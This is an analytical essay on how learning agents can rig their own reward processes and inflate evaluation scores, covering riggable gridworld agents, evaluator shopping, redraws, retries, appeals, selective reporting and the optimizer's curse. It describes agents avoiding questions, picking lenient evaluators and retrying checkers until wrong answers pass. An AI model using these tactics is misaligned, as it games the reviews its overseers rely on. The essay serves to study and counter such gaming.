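In the first setup, the standard agent asks the mother a pointless question. It already knows that she will say banker, but banking becomes its goal only once it hears her say so. It takes five moves instead of one and loses 0.4 for certain, since going straight for the money would be better under either goal.

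When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoids asking. Asking either parent would make medicine its goal and leave it with a reward of less than 1. If it doesn't ask, banking keeps half the weight in its goal, so taking the money is worth half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. Judged by the answer the mother would have given, the agent earns nothing and loses 0.1.

When all four pairs are equally likely, the agent asks the father only because he is nearer. The parents agree half the time, and the agent then earns 5.2 on average. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and loses 0.3 in moves, so its overall average is 2.45. This shortfall depends on the experimenters' decision to treat the mother as correct. Had they chosen the father, the same behaviour would have scored the full 5.2. Since there is no independent fact about which career is right, the shortfall measures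 how far the agent strayed from the evaluator it was supposed to use.

These simulations are very small, with 36 possible states and agents that know all the relevant probabilities. They show what an optimal agent does under each learning process, which is what the theory predicts, but they can't show how often deployed AI systems find such strategies.

### Making the unasked answer count

The counterfactual agent is the paper's remedy. The designer names a default policy $\pi$, and the agent's goal is whatever the original learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy:

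$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, not on what the agent actually does. Rewriting any learning process this way makes it uninfluenceable. In the gridworld, the default was to walk east to the mother, so her answer sets the goal whether or not the agent visits her.

The paper explains the idea with an envelope. If an agent's goal is whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is whatever the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put in its own note, but it learns nothing from that note about what would have been there otherwise.

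This remedy amounts to fixed evaluator assignment with the added rule that the named evaluator's answer counts even if the agent never asks for it. When the parents may disagree, the counterfactual agent makes the longer walk to the mother and earns 5.0, less than the 5.2 the standard agent expects. It also has to estimate what would have happened in a situation that never arises, which is easy on a board of twelve squares but could be very hard elsewhere. Someone still has to choose the default, so the remedy moves the choice of evaluator entirely from the agent to the designer.

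Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants an unriggable process therefore has to get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That conflicts with one of the main reasons for keeping people involved in training, which is to let them correct mistakes as they notice them.

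The counterfactual rule also holds the agent to what the mother would have said without their conversation, even if that conversation gives her good reasons to change her mind. Allowing for such changes is difficult. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences change over time, partly because of what an AI system does, and compares eight definitions of what it means for the system to serve them. Each definition either risks allowing influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too cautious to be practical.

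Another repair is purely algebraic and adjusts the goal after each action to cancel any expected shift. It makes any process unriggable, but like the construction behind the converse theorem, it can produce goals that reward one thing and penalise another when no evaluator asked for that.

### A fair lottery with a redraw

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss lotteries, but we can apply their definitions to one. Suppose again that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, but a fair lottery now decides which parent the child asks. The answer is banker with probability 1/2, and the expected reward is 5.5. The child has nothing to choose, so the process is unriggable. It is also uninfluenceable, because the result of the draw is a fact about the environment that the child merely discovers.

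Now let the child draw again after hearing "doctor", with both parents back in the lottery and the latest answer counting. Half the time the first answer is banker and the child stops. Otherwise the second draw gives banker half the time, so the probability of banker rises to 3/4 and the expected reward to 7.75. With up to $n$ draws,

$$P(\text{banker}) = 1 - 2^{-n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{expected reward} = 10 - 9 \cdot 2^{-n}$$

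With five draws, the child gets "banker" 97% of the time and an expected reward of 9.72, close to the 10 available by choosing the mother directly. (The next section calculates the gain when scores can take more than two values.) If the lottery excludes the parent who already answered, one redraw is enough, because a child who has heard "doctor" from the father can then only draw the mother.

After the child draws the father and hears "doctor", the expected goal depends on the child's policy. It is medicine if the child accepts the answer, and half banking and half medicine if the child draws again. The process is therefore riggable under the definition, even though every individual draw is fair.

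The child gains from a second draw only if the decision to draw again depends on the first answer. A child who must draw twice and keep the second answer, regardless of the first, gets banker with probability 1/2. The probability is the same for a child who decides before the first draw whether to draw once or twice. The organiser therefore only needs to ban second draws that depend on what the first evaluator said.

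Penalizing redraws may not stop them, and it can turn them into a sure loss. Suppose the child may redraw once, with a penalty of 2 points whichever career results. A child who has heard "doctor" can accept it for a reward of 1, or redraw for an even chance of 8 or −1 after the penalty, which averages 3.5. The child redraws, and ends up 2 points worse off under either goal than if the child had accepted. The penalty would have to exceed 4.5 to deter the child.

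### A fixed evaluator whom the agent need not ask

Naming the mother in advance and allowing only one question prevents both evaluator shopping and redraws, but the agent can still choose not to ask. The gridworld run in which both parents would say "doctor" isolates this problem, because the choice of parent makes no difference. The process in that run is riggable only because an agent that asks nobody keeps a half share in banking.

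More generally, suppose the child thinks the mother will say banker with probability $p$, and the process gives banking a weight of $d$ if nobody asks her. The expected weight on banking is $p$ if the child asks and $d$ if not, so the process is unriggable only if $d = p$. An even split meets this condition when the child thinks both answers are equally likely, but not once a hint moves $p$ away from $1/2$.

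Suppose a child is 80% sure that the mother will say doctor, ignoring the cost of moving. Asking is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Taking the money without asking is worth half of 10, or 5, so the child doesn't ask. Under the counterfactual remedy, silence counts as whatever the mother would probably have said. Taking the money without asking is then worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the child prefers to ask.

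A cruder rule is to treat silence as "doctor". The process is still riggable by the definition, because 0 differs from 0.2. But silence is now worth 1, so the child has no reason to avoid the question. If the organiser mainly wants the agent to ask, a default the agent dislikes may be good enough.

### The case for letting the agent choose

All of this assumes that choosing the evaluator can change the goal. If every evaluator is trying to report the same goal, an agent that chooses well may simply learn faster. Freedman and colleagues study this case with a model called the hidden utility bandit. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options, or "arms", whose payoffs are uncertain. In the hidden version, the agent receives the value of each item an arm produces but can't see what that value is. At each step it either pulls an arm or pays a teacher to compare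 two items. A teacher with reliability $\beta$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(i) - U(j))}}$$

where $U$ is the true value, or utility, which all the teachers share. A teacher with $\beta = 0$ answers at random, and a very high $\beta$ means almost no mistakes. The system that Freedman and colleagues propose, Active Teacher Selection, keeps a running estimate of the utilities and of what each arm produces. It then searches ahead by simulation for the action, whether a pull or a question, that should earn the most over time.

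In the main test, the system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. Over 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, the system earned more reward when it could choose the professor than when a random professor answered. With random professors, it typically failed to find the best conference.

However, the lottery drew from a poor pool. One professor answered completely at random, and another had a reliability of 0.01. On a 7-point difference in relevance, the largest in the paper's worked example, the second professor would pick the better item only 52% of the time. Two in three of the lottery's answers were therefore close to random. An organiser could have removed most of the lottery's disadvantage by dropping those two professors from the pool, without letting the system choose whom to ask.

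A better reason to let the agent choose is that the most useful teacher can change as the agent learns. In the conference example, whether the first conference beats the second depends on whether application papers are worth 8 or 6, when benchmark papers are worth 5. Only a professor who sometimes errs can help here, because a teacher's mistakes reveal the size of a gap. In practice, the professor with reliability 0.01 is too noisy to help, since separating the two cases would take tens of thousands of comparisons. But Barnett and colleagues found that the best choice did change in a simulation with 21 teachers whose reliabilities ran from 0 to 4. A reliable teacher was best early on, for learning which items were better, and a less reliable one was best later, for learning by how much. Choosing the most informative teacher for each question beat both random choice and always asking the most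 reliable one, and an organiser who names the teachers in advance can't easily match that.

A system of this kind has no motive to shop for favorable teachers because its reward comes from the hidden utility. A teacher's answer changes what the system believes about the utility but not the utility itself, so a favorable answer that is wrong only leads the system to pull worse arms. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, the environment fixes the goal and the learning process is uninfluenceable.

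Even a redraw becomes harmless if both answers count. Suppose there is a fact about which career suits the child, each parent independently gets it right 80% of the time, and the child starts out evenly split. After one parent says doctor, the child is 80% sure of medicine. If the child dislikes this and asks the other parent, there is a 32% chance of hearing banker, which lowers the figure to 50%, and a 68% chance of hearing doctor again, which raises it to 94%. On average, the figure stays at 80%, so the child can't expect to move the answer by asking again. The child gained in the redraw example because the second answer replaced the first.

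The vaccine trial that Freedman and colleagues simulate is an especially clear case of a shared truth, because its "teachers" are COVID-19 tests that all measure the same thing with different accuracy. They range from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. A comparison strategy that vaccinated at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more than Active Teacher Selection, but it did not identify which vaccine worked best. Skipping tests can still save money, though it can't make the vaccines work better.

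What the agent selects teachers for also matters. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) had a simulated student pick among five teachers by how much reward each had brought, not by how much it would learn. The student took 93% of its advice from the teacher who offered the smallest prize for reaching the target. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to that teacher's small penalty for each step, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the student rarely picked another teacher with a smaller penalty and a larger prize. All five teachers were guiding the student to the same square, so its goal never changed. If they had been teaching different goals, the same selection rule could have let one teacher determine the student's goal almost entirely.

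Assuming a shared utility removes the motive to shop, but the assumption may be false. If the mother and father want different things, a system built this way will treat their disagreement as error. Freedman and colleagues estimate a teacher's reliability from how often that teacher picks the item already known to be worse. A teacher who sincerely prefers that item would look unreliable, and the system might stop asking them.

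Freedman and colleagues warn that biased reliability estimates could lead a system to ask some groups of people too rarely, and suggest auditing the estimates and placing fairness constraints on who gets asked. A single reliability figure can also mislead when a teacher is reliable on most questions but unusual on a few, as the strict Thai examiner was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, notes that many models for choosing annotators assume an annotator's expertise is the same in every context.

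## How retries, appeals, timing and discarded answers become a best-of-n choice

The child who redrew after hearing "doctor" could get only two answers. When evaluators instead give scores on a scale, an agent that can ask again does best by keeping the highest score, which is a best-of-n choice. The gain depends on how many judgments the agent collects and how much they vary, and assigning evaluators by a fair lottery limits neither.

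### The best of several fair judgments

Suppose $n$ independent judgments of one essay follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the essay's quality, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If there are two, the higher one equals their average plus half the gap between them:

$$\max(X_1, X_2) = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} + \frac{|X_1 - X_2|}{2}$$

The average is unbiased, so the agent's expected gain is half the expected gap. The expected gap is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13\sigma$, so the expected gain is about $0.56\sigma$.

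With more judgments, the symmetry of the bell curve makes the gain half the expected distance between the highest and the lowest. *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011) gives that distance as 1.692 standard deviations for three draws and 2.325 for five, so the gains are 0.85 and 1.16. For any $n$, the highest score falls below a value $x$ only if all $n$ scores do. That has probability $F(x)^n$, where $F(x)$ is the probability for a single score. The expected maximum in standard deviations is then

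$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n F(x)^{n-1} f(x)\, dx$$

where $f$ is the standard normal density and $F$ its cumulative probability. No general formula solves this integral, as *Sampling with Costs* (2015) notes, but a computer can evaluate it for any $n$.

| Judgments | Gain in standard deviations | Points gained, same evaluator each time | Points gained, new evaluator each time |
|---|---|---|---|
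| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25.1 | 35.5 |

The last two columns use the earlier 100-point example, in which leniency and answer noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Asking the same evaluator again redraws only the noise, so the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Asking a new evaluator also redraws the leniency, which raises it to 14.1. For an essay worth 60, the best of five scores averages 71.6 if they all come from one randomly drawn evaluator and 76.4 if each comes from a new one.

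By trying new evaluators, the agent also learns who is lenient. Leniency accounts for half the variance in this example, so on average it also accounts for half of the 16.4 points. The other half comes from noise, which doesn't carry over to the next essay. If the agent takes that essay straight to the evaluator who gave the top score, it can expect about 8.2 points more than the pool mean without any retry.

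The first retry helps the most, raising the expected best score by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from ten judgments to a hundred raises it by only 0.97. For very large $n$, the total gain grows like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, a result that *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) uses in a proof about random networks.

### Passing eventually

Often the agent only needs to clear a pass mark. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the agent passes at least once with probability

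$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose the essay worth 60 needs 75 to pass. One random evaluator passes it 14% of the time. Submitting it to five random evaluators raises the chance of at least one pass to 54%. Submitting it five times to the same randomly drawn evaluator raises the chance to only about 39%, because a strict evaluator is likely to fail it every time.

Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, study this problem in registries of "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent reads when a task calls for them. A registry can test a skill by running the agent with and without it. In their simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times to an exam that is sound for a single attempt passed at least once 42.4% of the time. If the exams are independent, the chance of passing each one is only 2.7%.

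An agent can also submit new work each time. Suppose an AI system answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. On one attempt, the checker accepts a correct answer 9% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. If the system retries until the checker accepts an answer, the accepted answer is wrong two times in three. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If one attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability $a$ and an accepted wrong one with probability $b$, the final answer is wrong with probability $b/(a+b)$, after an average of $1/(a+b)$ attempts, or 3.7 in this example. Retrying doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but it raises the share of questions that end with an accepted wrong answer from 18% to 67%.

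### Retries that cost something

An agent that pays for each attempt has to decide when to stop. Let $c$ be the cost of an attempt in points, and let $V$ be the most that an agent about to start can expect, after subtracting the cost of all its attempts. Suppose the agent has just received a score of $x$. It has already paid for that attempt, so if it gives up $x$ and continues, it is back at the start and can expect $V$. It should therefore keep $x$ if $x$ is at least $V$, and try again otherwise. This means that $V = E[\max(X, V)] - c$, which rearranges to

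$$E\big[(X - V)^+\big] = c$$

where $(X-V)^+$ is the amount by which the next score beats $V$, or zero if it doesn't. The left side is what one more attempt would add on average to a score of $V$, so the agent stops once another attempt would cost more than it is worth. Economists call $V$ a reservation value. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter that derives the rule for someone selling a house, shows that the same rule is best whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier offer. An offer too low to accept when it arrived is still too low later.

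If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each attempt deducts 2 points, the agent should accept the first score of 80 or more, which takes five attempts on average. This rule gives the following results for the essay worth 60 when each attempt gets a new evaluator.

| Cost of an attempt | Accept the first score of at least | Average attempts | Average score accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 75.3 | 7.2 | 82.5 |
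| 2 points | 70.0 | 4.2 | 78.3 |
| 5 points | 61.3 | 2.2 | 72.1 |
| 10 points | 52.7 | 1.4 | 67.1 |

Even when an agent loses the equivalent of 10 points with each attempt, the accepted score is 7 points too high on average. These losses also make the gain unequal among agents, because an agent that loses less per attempt sets a higher threshold for accepting a score and makes more attempts.

In *Retaking the SAT*, Vigdor and Clotfelter (2003) used a search model of this kind to study applicants to three selective universities. The most common admissions policy, which counts only an applicant's highest score, gives applicants a strong incentive to retake the test. This policy disadvantages people who find testing burdensome, who value college admission less, or who are pessimistic about their own ability.

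Students seem to aim for round-number scores rather than a threshold they have calculated. VoxEU's *Take two* reports that, among students who finished high school between 2006 and 2014, retaking rates jump at almost every multiple of 100 points, by as much as 12 percentage points. The cost of a test can't explain why so many students would choose round numbers.

### Appeals by one side or both

Suppose an agent wins any hearing with probability $p$. It can appeal a loss to a new evaluator, whose decision is final, but nobody can appeal a win. The agent wins either at the first hearing or on appeal, with total probability

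$$p + (1-p)p = p(2-p)$$

An even chance becomes 75%, and a 30% chance becomes 51%.

If both sides can appeal and the loser always does, the second hearing decides every case and the agent's chance goes back to $p$. The first hearing has no effect on the result. But a right that both sides have on paper may still favour the side that uses it more. If the agent appeals a share $a$ of its losses and its opponent appeals a share $b$ of theirs, the agent wins with probability

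$$p + p(1-p)(a - b)$$

In an evenly matched case, an agent that always appeals against an opponent who appeals 40% of the time wins 65% of the time.

The possibility of an appeal can also change the first decision. In a formal model, Hübert (2019) finds that an unbiased trial judge may make systematically biased decisions when the losing side can appeal. If the judge dislikes reversal enough, the bias favours the side with more resources.

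School examinations come close to the one-sided case. According to *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*, schools in England challenged 58,830 AS and A-level grades in summer 2025, of which 24.0% went up and less than 0.1% went down. The GCSE figures given earlier are similar. Under the rules described in Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation*, reviews of coursework moderation can only confirm or raise a grade, so a pupil risks no marks by asking for one.

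A review may overturn only some losing results instead of making a completely new draw. In *Fairness at the heart of proposed changes to marking reviews and appeals*, Julie Swan, then an executive director at Ofqual, objected to giving some students "a second bite of the cherry" when the first mark was appropriate. If a review overturns a share $r$ of losing results, the agent's chance of winning is $p + (1-p)r$. A strict standard for changing marks makes $r$ small, but any gain still goes to the people who ask for a review.

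### Waiting for the right evaluator

An agent can get a best-of-n choice from a single judgment if it can see which evaluator is next and choose when to submit. Suppose a court assigns cases by a published rota and a lawyer can file at any of the next five turns. The lawyer files when the most lenient of the five judges is due. Leniency has a standard deviation of 10 points in the running example, so the average gain is 1.16 × 10 = 11.6 points.

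If the rota is hidden, the lawyer gains nothing on average by waiting, because every turn has the same expected leniency. Partial information, such as a rumour about who is on duty, gives a smaller gain than knowing the rota. If the lawyer's guesses about leniency have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, choosing among five turns gains half as much as it would with a known rota, or 5.8 points.

A hidden rota may not stay hidden. If five judges take turns in a fixed order and the court publishes their names with each decision, anyone who has watched a full cycle can work out who is next. The judge's name also has to stay secret until the lawyer can no longer withdraw the case. If the lawyer learns the name after filing and can drop the case and refile, a hidden rota protects the court no better than a visible one, except that refiling costs extra.

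An agent can combine timing with retries. If it waits for the most lenient of five evaluators and then keeps the best of that evaluator's five answers, it gains 11.6 points from leniency and 11.6 from noise. The total of 23.3 is more than it would gain from the best of ten new evaluators.

### Dropping the low scores

Suppose an agent collects a large number of scores and reports the average of those above the middle. The surviving scores follow half of a bell curve, with the density that Finch (2011), in *Mean Width of a Regular Cross-Polytope*, gives for a normal distribution folded at its centre. The average is

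$$\int_0^\infty x \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2}\, dx = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

standard deviations above the true mean. With a new evaluator for every score, that is 11.3 points. The surviving scores also look more reliable, because their standard deviation is 8.5 points instead of 14.1.

Dropping even one score, the lowest of five, raises the reported average by 0.29 standard deviations, or 4.1 points. Reporting only the top tenth of a large batch raises it by 24.8 points.

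Choosing the best result in each part of a test raises a score more than choosing the best whole test. If a student sits a two-section test twice, and the errors in all four section scores are independent with the same standard deviation, sending the better total raises the score by 0.80 of that standard deviation on average. Superscoring, which takes the better result in each section, raises each section score by 0.56 and the total by 1.13.

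The advantage goes only to people who can retake the test. *Best vs. All* (Kannan, Niu and colleagues, 2021) models a college that wants to admit strong students and reject weak ones. Two equally able groups of students take its exam, but one group can sit it once and the other twice. Suppose 80% of strong students and 20% of weak ones pass on a single attempt. If students can report just their best result, 96% of strong students and 36% of weak ones with a second chance pass. When half the students have a second chance and 40% are strong, the share of strong students among those admitted is 68%, compared with 73% if everyone sits the exam once.

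Kannan and colleagues find that when students must report every result, the college admits those who passed the first time and ignores later attempts, so the outcome is the same as if everyone had taken the exam once. This assumes that students can't hide a result, and that fewer than half of them are strong but enough are for the exam to be useful. Kannan and colleagues also cite figures from the ACT, the other main American admissions test, that show an inequality like the one in the model. Among students with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree, 62% retook the test, compared with 36% of those whose parents had not attended college.

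### What limits the gain

Correlation between judgments reduces what the agent can gain from having several. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, they share a common part that no retry can change, and the gain from the best of $n$ is

$$m_n\, \sigma\, \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

In the running example, half the variance in answers comes from the evaluator's leniency, so answers from the same evaluator have a correlation of 0.5. This reduced the gain from 16.4 points to 11.6, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 5.2. An AI judge that always gives the same answer to the same input has a correlation of 1, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the question unless it changes the wording.

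Disagreement between evaluators increases the gain from taking the best score. If two evaluators' errors are always equal and opposite, the better of their two scores gains 0.80 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for independent errors. An agent with only one retry should therefore look for an evaluator whose tastes differ from the first one's. This hardly helps when there are many judgments because, as *On the cover time of the emerging giant* points out, independent scores already come close to the greatest possible gain.

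When the pool of examiners is small, a candidate soon reaches the most lenient one. Take the Thai essay that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8, and suppose each would give the same mark again. The better of two different examiners' marks averages 7.7, up from 5.3 for one examiner, and the best of all three is 8, which further attempts can't improve. But if the marks also contain noise, the candidate can continue to gain by asking the most lenient examiner again. The marking scale also limits the gain, because an essay worth 95 can't rise by 16 points on a scale that stops at 100.

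A cap on attempts limits $n$ directly, although preventing the first retry matters most. The rule for which score counts also matters. If the agent must give up its current score to try again, it can't return to that score after a bad draw. With five attempts and no penalty for retrying, it then gains 12.9 points using the best strategy, compared with 16.4 if it can keep its highest score.

### Fair draws and a biased result

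These calculations all assume fair draws. Even if the first four evaluators were harsh, the expected score from the fifth is still 60 before they read the essay. An auditor who checks each draw separately will find nothing wrong. The bias arises because the agent uses the scores to decide which one to report, or when to stop asking.

Statisticians call the second of these optional stopping. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) imagines an experimenter who wants a statistician to reject a true hypothesis. With a fixed sample, the test in the example wrongly rejects about once in a thousand times. But if the experimenter checks after each observation and stops as soon as the test rejects, the test is certain to reject eventually. Choosing when to stop is enough to cause this, even when every observation is included in the test.

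Robbins adds that this can happen without anyone being dishonest, since the experimenter and the statistician "are often the same person". The safest remedy is to fix the sample size in advance, but Robbins considers this often too rigid and suggests keeping the size within narrow limits instead. One of the few earlier discussions Robbins could cite was about experiments on extrasensory perception.

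Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulations to measure the effect of more ordinary habits. A standard test should find a nonexistent effect 5% of the time. If researchers test 20 people per group and then add 10 more per group when the result isn't significant, the rate rises to 7.7%. This is lower than the 9.75% for two independent tests because the second test reuses the first 20 people per group, so the results are correlated. Researchers who start with 10 people per group and test again after each addition, up to 50, find a false effect 22.1% of the time. Those who combine the extra batch of 10 with three other kinds of flexibility find one 60.7% of the time.

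Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment to show what such flexibility permits. They found a statistically significant difference in age, by date of birth, between students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" and students who had heard another song, with the first group almost a year and a half younger.

AI evaluation has the same problem. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated a registry that reruns a standard significance test after every new task and admits a skill as soon as the test favours it. The registry admitted useless skills 20.0% to 34.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

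Reporting every answer doesn't fully remove the bias. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) analyses repeating a pass-or-fail trial until the first pass. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of passing. An agent that passes at once reports a success rate of 100%, one that needs two attempts reports 50%, and one that needs three reports 33%. Across many agents, the reported rates average about 69%, even though nobody has hidden a failure. Dividing total passes by total attempts gives about 50%, the correct rate, because each agent passes once and needs two attempts on average. Averaging the rates gives too high a figure because it counts one agent's single attempt as much as another agent's ten.

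Shin and colleagues also show that returning more often to whatever has scored well biases the averages downward, if which average to examine and when to stop are fixed in advance. An agent that gets a harsh first score from an evaluator may never return to discover that the score was bad luck. After a generous first score, it returns and tends to get more ordinary scores. The agent's records therefore tend to make evaluators look harsher than they are.

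### When a second judgment corrects a mistake

One argument for allowing retries is that first judgments are often wrong, and without a second look the mistakes would remain. The strength of this argument depends on what happens to the first answer. In the running example, suppose an agent can ask one more random evaluator.

| What counts | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| The first score, with no retry | 0 | 14.1 |
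| The second score, if the first was too low | +5.6 | 14.1 |
| The better of two scores | +8.0 | 14.1 |
| The average of both, if the first was too low | +2.8 | 12.2 |
| The average of two scores, for everyone | 0 | 10.0 |

A first score is "too low" here if it is below the essay's quality; otherwise it stands. Replacing a low score, or keeping the better of the two, leaves errors as large as those of a single score but biases them upward. Averaging both scores after a low one is more accurate than using a single score, though some upward bias remains because only disappointed agents ask for a second. Averaging two scores for everyone removes that bias but requires second judgments that nobody asked for.

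Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gives a reason to let the losing side decide whether to appeal. Litigants often know something about whether a decision was wrong, and appeals let society use that knowledge while rehearing only some cases.

The argument works if people with good cases appeal and others don't. Suppose 100 pupils deserve to pass and 100 deserve to fail, and markers are right 90% of the time. The first marking fails 10 deserving pupils and passes 10 undeserving ones, which makes 20 mistakes. If everyone who failed appeals to an equally accurate marker, 9 of the deserving pupils pass, but so do 9 more undeserving ones, leaving 20 mistakes. If only the 10 deserving pupils appeal, 11 mistakes remain, and 10 of them are passes that nobody has a reason to challenge.

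A fee charged only for unsuccessful appeals can help separate deserving pupils from undeserving ones. According to Ofqual (2016), exam boards charged an average of £31 to review a GCSE unit in 2016, and only if they found no marking error. At the success rates in this example, a deserving pupil would expect to pay about £3 and an undeserving one about £28. The difference deters weak appeals only if pupils know which group they are in and the higher grade isn't worth much more than the fee. With a 10% chance of success, an undeserving pupil would still gain by appealing if the higher grade were worth more than £279.

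## Why a selected score overstates quality, and what optimizing it does

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth 0, each with an unbiased estimate whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is on average worth 0.85 less than estimated. A best-of-n score is a special case in which the options are n judgments of the same work.

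The curse weakens as the real differences between the options grow, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. A mistake in the simulation had made the curse look much milder, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures. The three options are evenly spaced, and the gap is the distance between neighboring options.

| Gap | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment | Figure first published |
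|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With a gap of 2, people pick the best option 92% of the time and still overestimate their choice by 0.21. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the decision may be good and that only the estimate is too optimistic. He sees a similar structure in the winner's curse, where the contractor who bids lowest for a job has probably underestimated its cost.

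### A short proof and a remedy

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its unbiased estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate $w$, for winner, and the truly best option $b$. Then

$$E[V_w] \;\ge\; E[V_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; E[\mu_w]$$

The first inequality holds because no estimate is higher than the winner's. The equality holds because $V_b$ is unbiased, and the last step holds because no option has a higher true value than $b$. So the winner's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher unless the best option always has the highest estimate. The proof doesn't assume that the estimates are normally distributed or independent.

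The Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate toward the average before comparing them. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the estimates have normal errors with variance $\sigma^2$. An option with estimate $V$ is then worth, on average,

$$E[\mu \mid V] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

The noisier an estimate is, the more the formula shrinks it toward $m$. If we pick the option with the highest shrunken value, its true value will on average equal that shrunken value, because the choice depends only on the estimates and the formula already gives the average true value of options with those estimates.

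If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the selected item's estimated quality but doesn't change the ranking. If some are noisier than others, it can change the ranking too. Suppose essays in a class average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and evaluators have the leniency and noise of the running example. One essay has a single mark of 80 from a random evaluator, while another averages 76 across five. The 80 shrinks to 66.7 and the 76 to 71.4, so the second essay has the higher expected quality.

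The remedy needs reasonable values for $m$ and both variances. Smith and Winkler, and separately Gelman and two co-authors, used hierarchical Bayesian methods, which can estimate such quantities from the options themselves. The remedy also assumes that the reader sees every estimate. If each pupil in the class secretly collects five marks and reports the highest, the reported marks average 76.4. A teacher who shrinks them as if they were single marks gets an average of 65.5, which is still 5.5 points too high.

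### Better work or a kinder judge

When an agent sends a finished essay worth 60 points to five evaluators, the best of their scores averages 76.4. The essay doesn't change, so the extra 16.4 points are all error.

But an agent may instead write five drafts and send each to a different random evaluator. The top score then tends to go to a good draft that also met a kind evaluator. Let quality vary between drafts with variance $\sigma_q^2$ and let the scoring error, leniency and noise together, have variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If both are normal and independent, the shrinkage formula applies with $\sigma_q^2$ in place of $\tau^2$. The agent chooses by score alone, so the formula holds for the winning draft as well, and the real share of the gain is

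$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

For the best of five, with a scoring error of 14.1 points, this works out as follows.

| Standard deviation of quality | Gain in score | Real gain | Error | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same essay) | 16.4 | 0 | 16.4 | 0% |
| 5 | 17.4 | 1.9 | 15.5 | 11% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 33% |
| 20 | 28.5 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 67% |

An agent that changes a few words between submissions is close to the case in the top row. It can truthfully claim to have revised its work, but almost all of its gain in score is error.

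Scoring every draft with the same evaluator works better here than drawing an evaluator at random for each draft, because differences in leniency between evaluators can't decide which draft wins. With a quality spread of 10, switching from random to fixed assignment lowers the gain in score from 20.1 to 16.4 but raises the gain in actual quality from 6.7 to 8.2.

The best way to use a fixed number of judgments also depends on whether the aim is to find good work or to measure it accurately. Suppose an agent can get 25 judgments from random evaluators, and quality again has a standard deviation of 10. If it writes 25 drafts and gets one mark for each, the top-scoring draft is really 11.3 points better than an average draft, but its score is 22.7 points too high. If it writes five drafts and gets five marks for each, the top-scoring draft is 9.8 points better and its score is only 3.9 points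 too high. An agent that just wants a good essay should therefore write 25 drafts, but someone who has to rely on the score would much prefer that it write five.

### Goodhart's law

So far the agent has only picked from work it already had, but it can also train on its scores or keep revising to raise them. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide to its target once someone selects or optimizes for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

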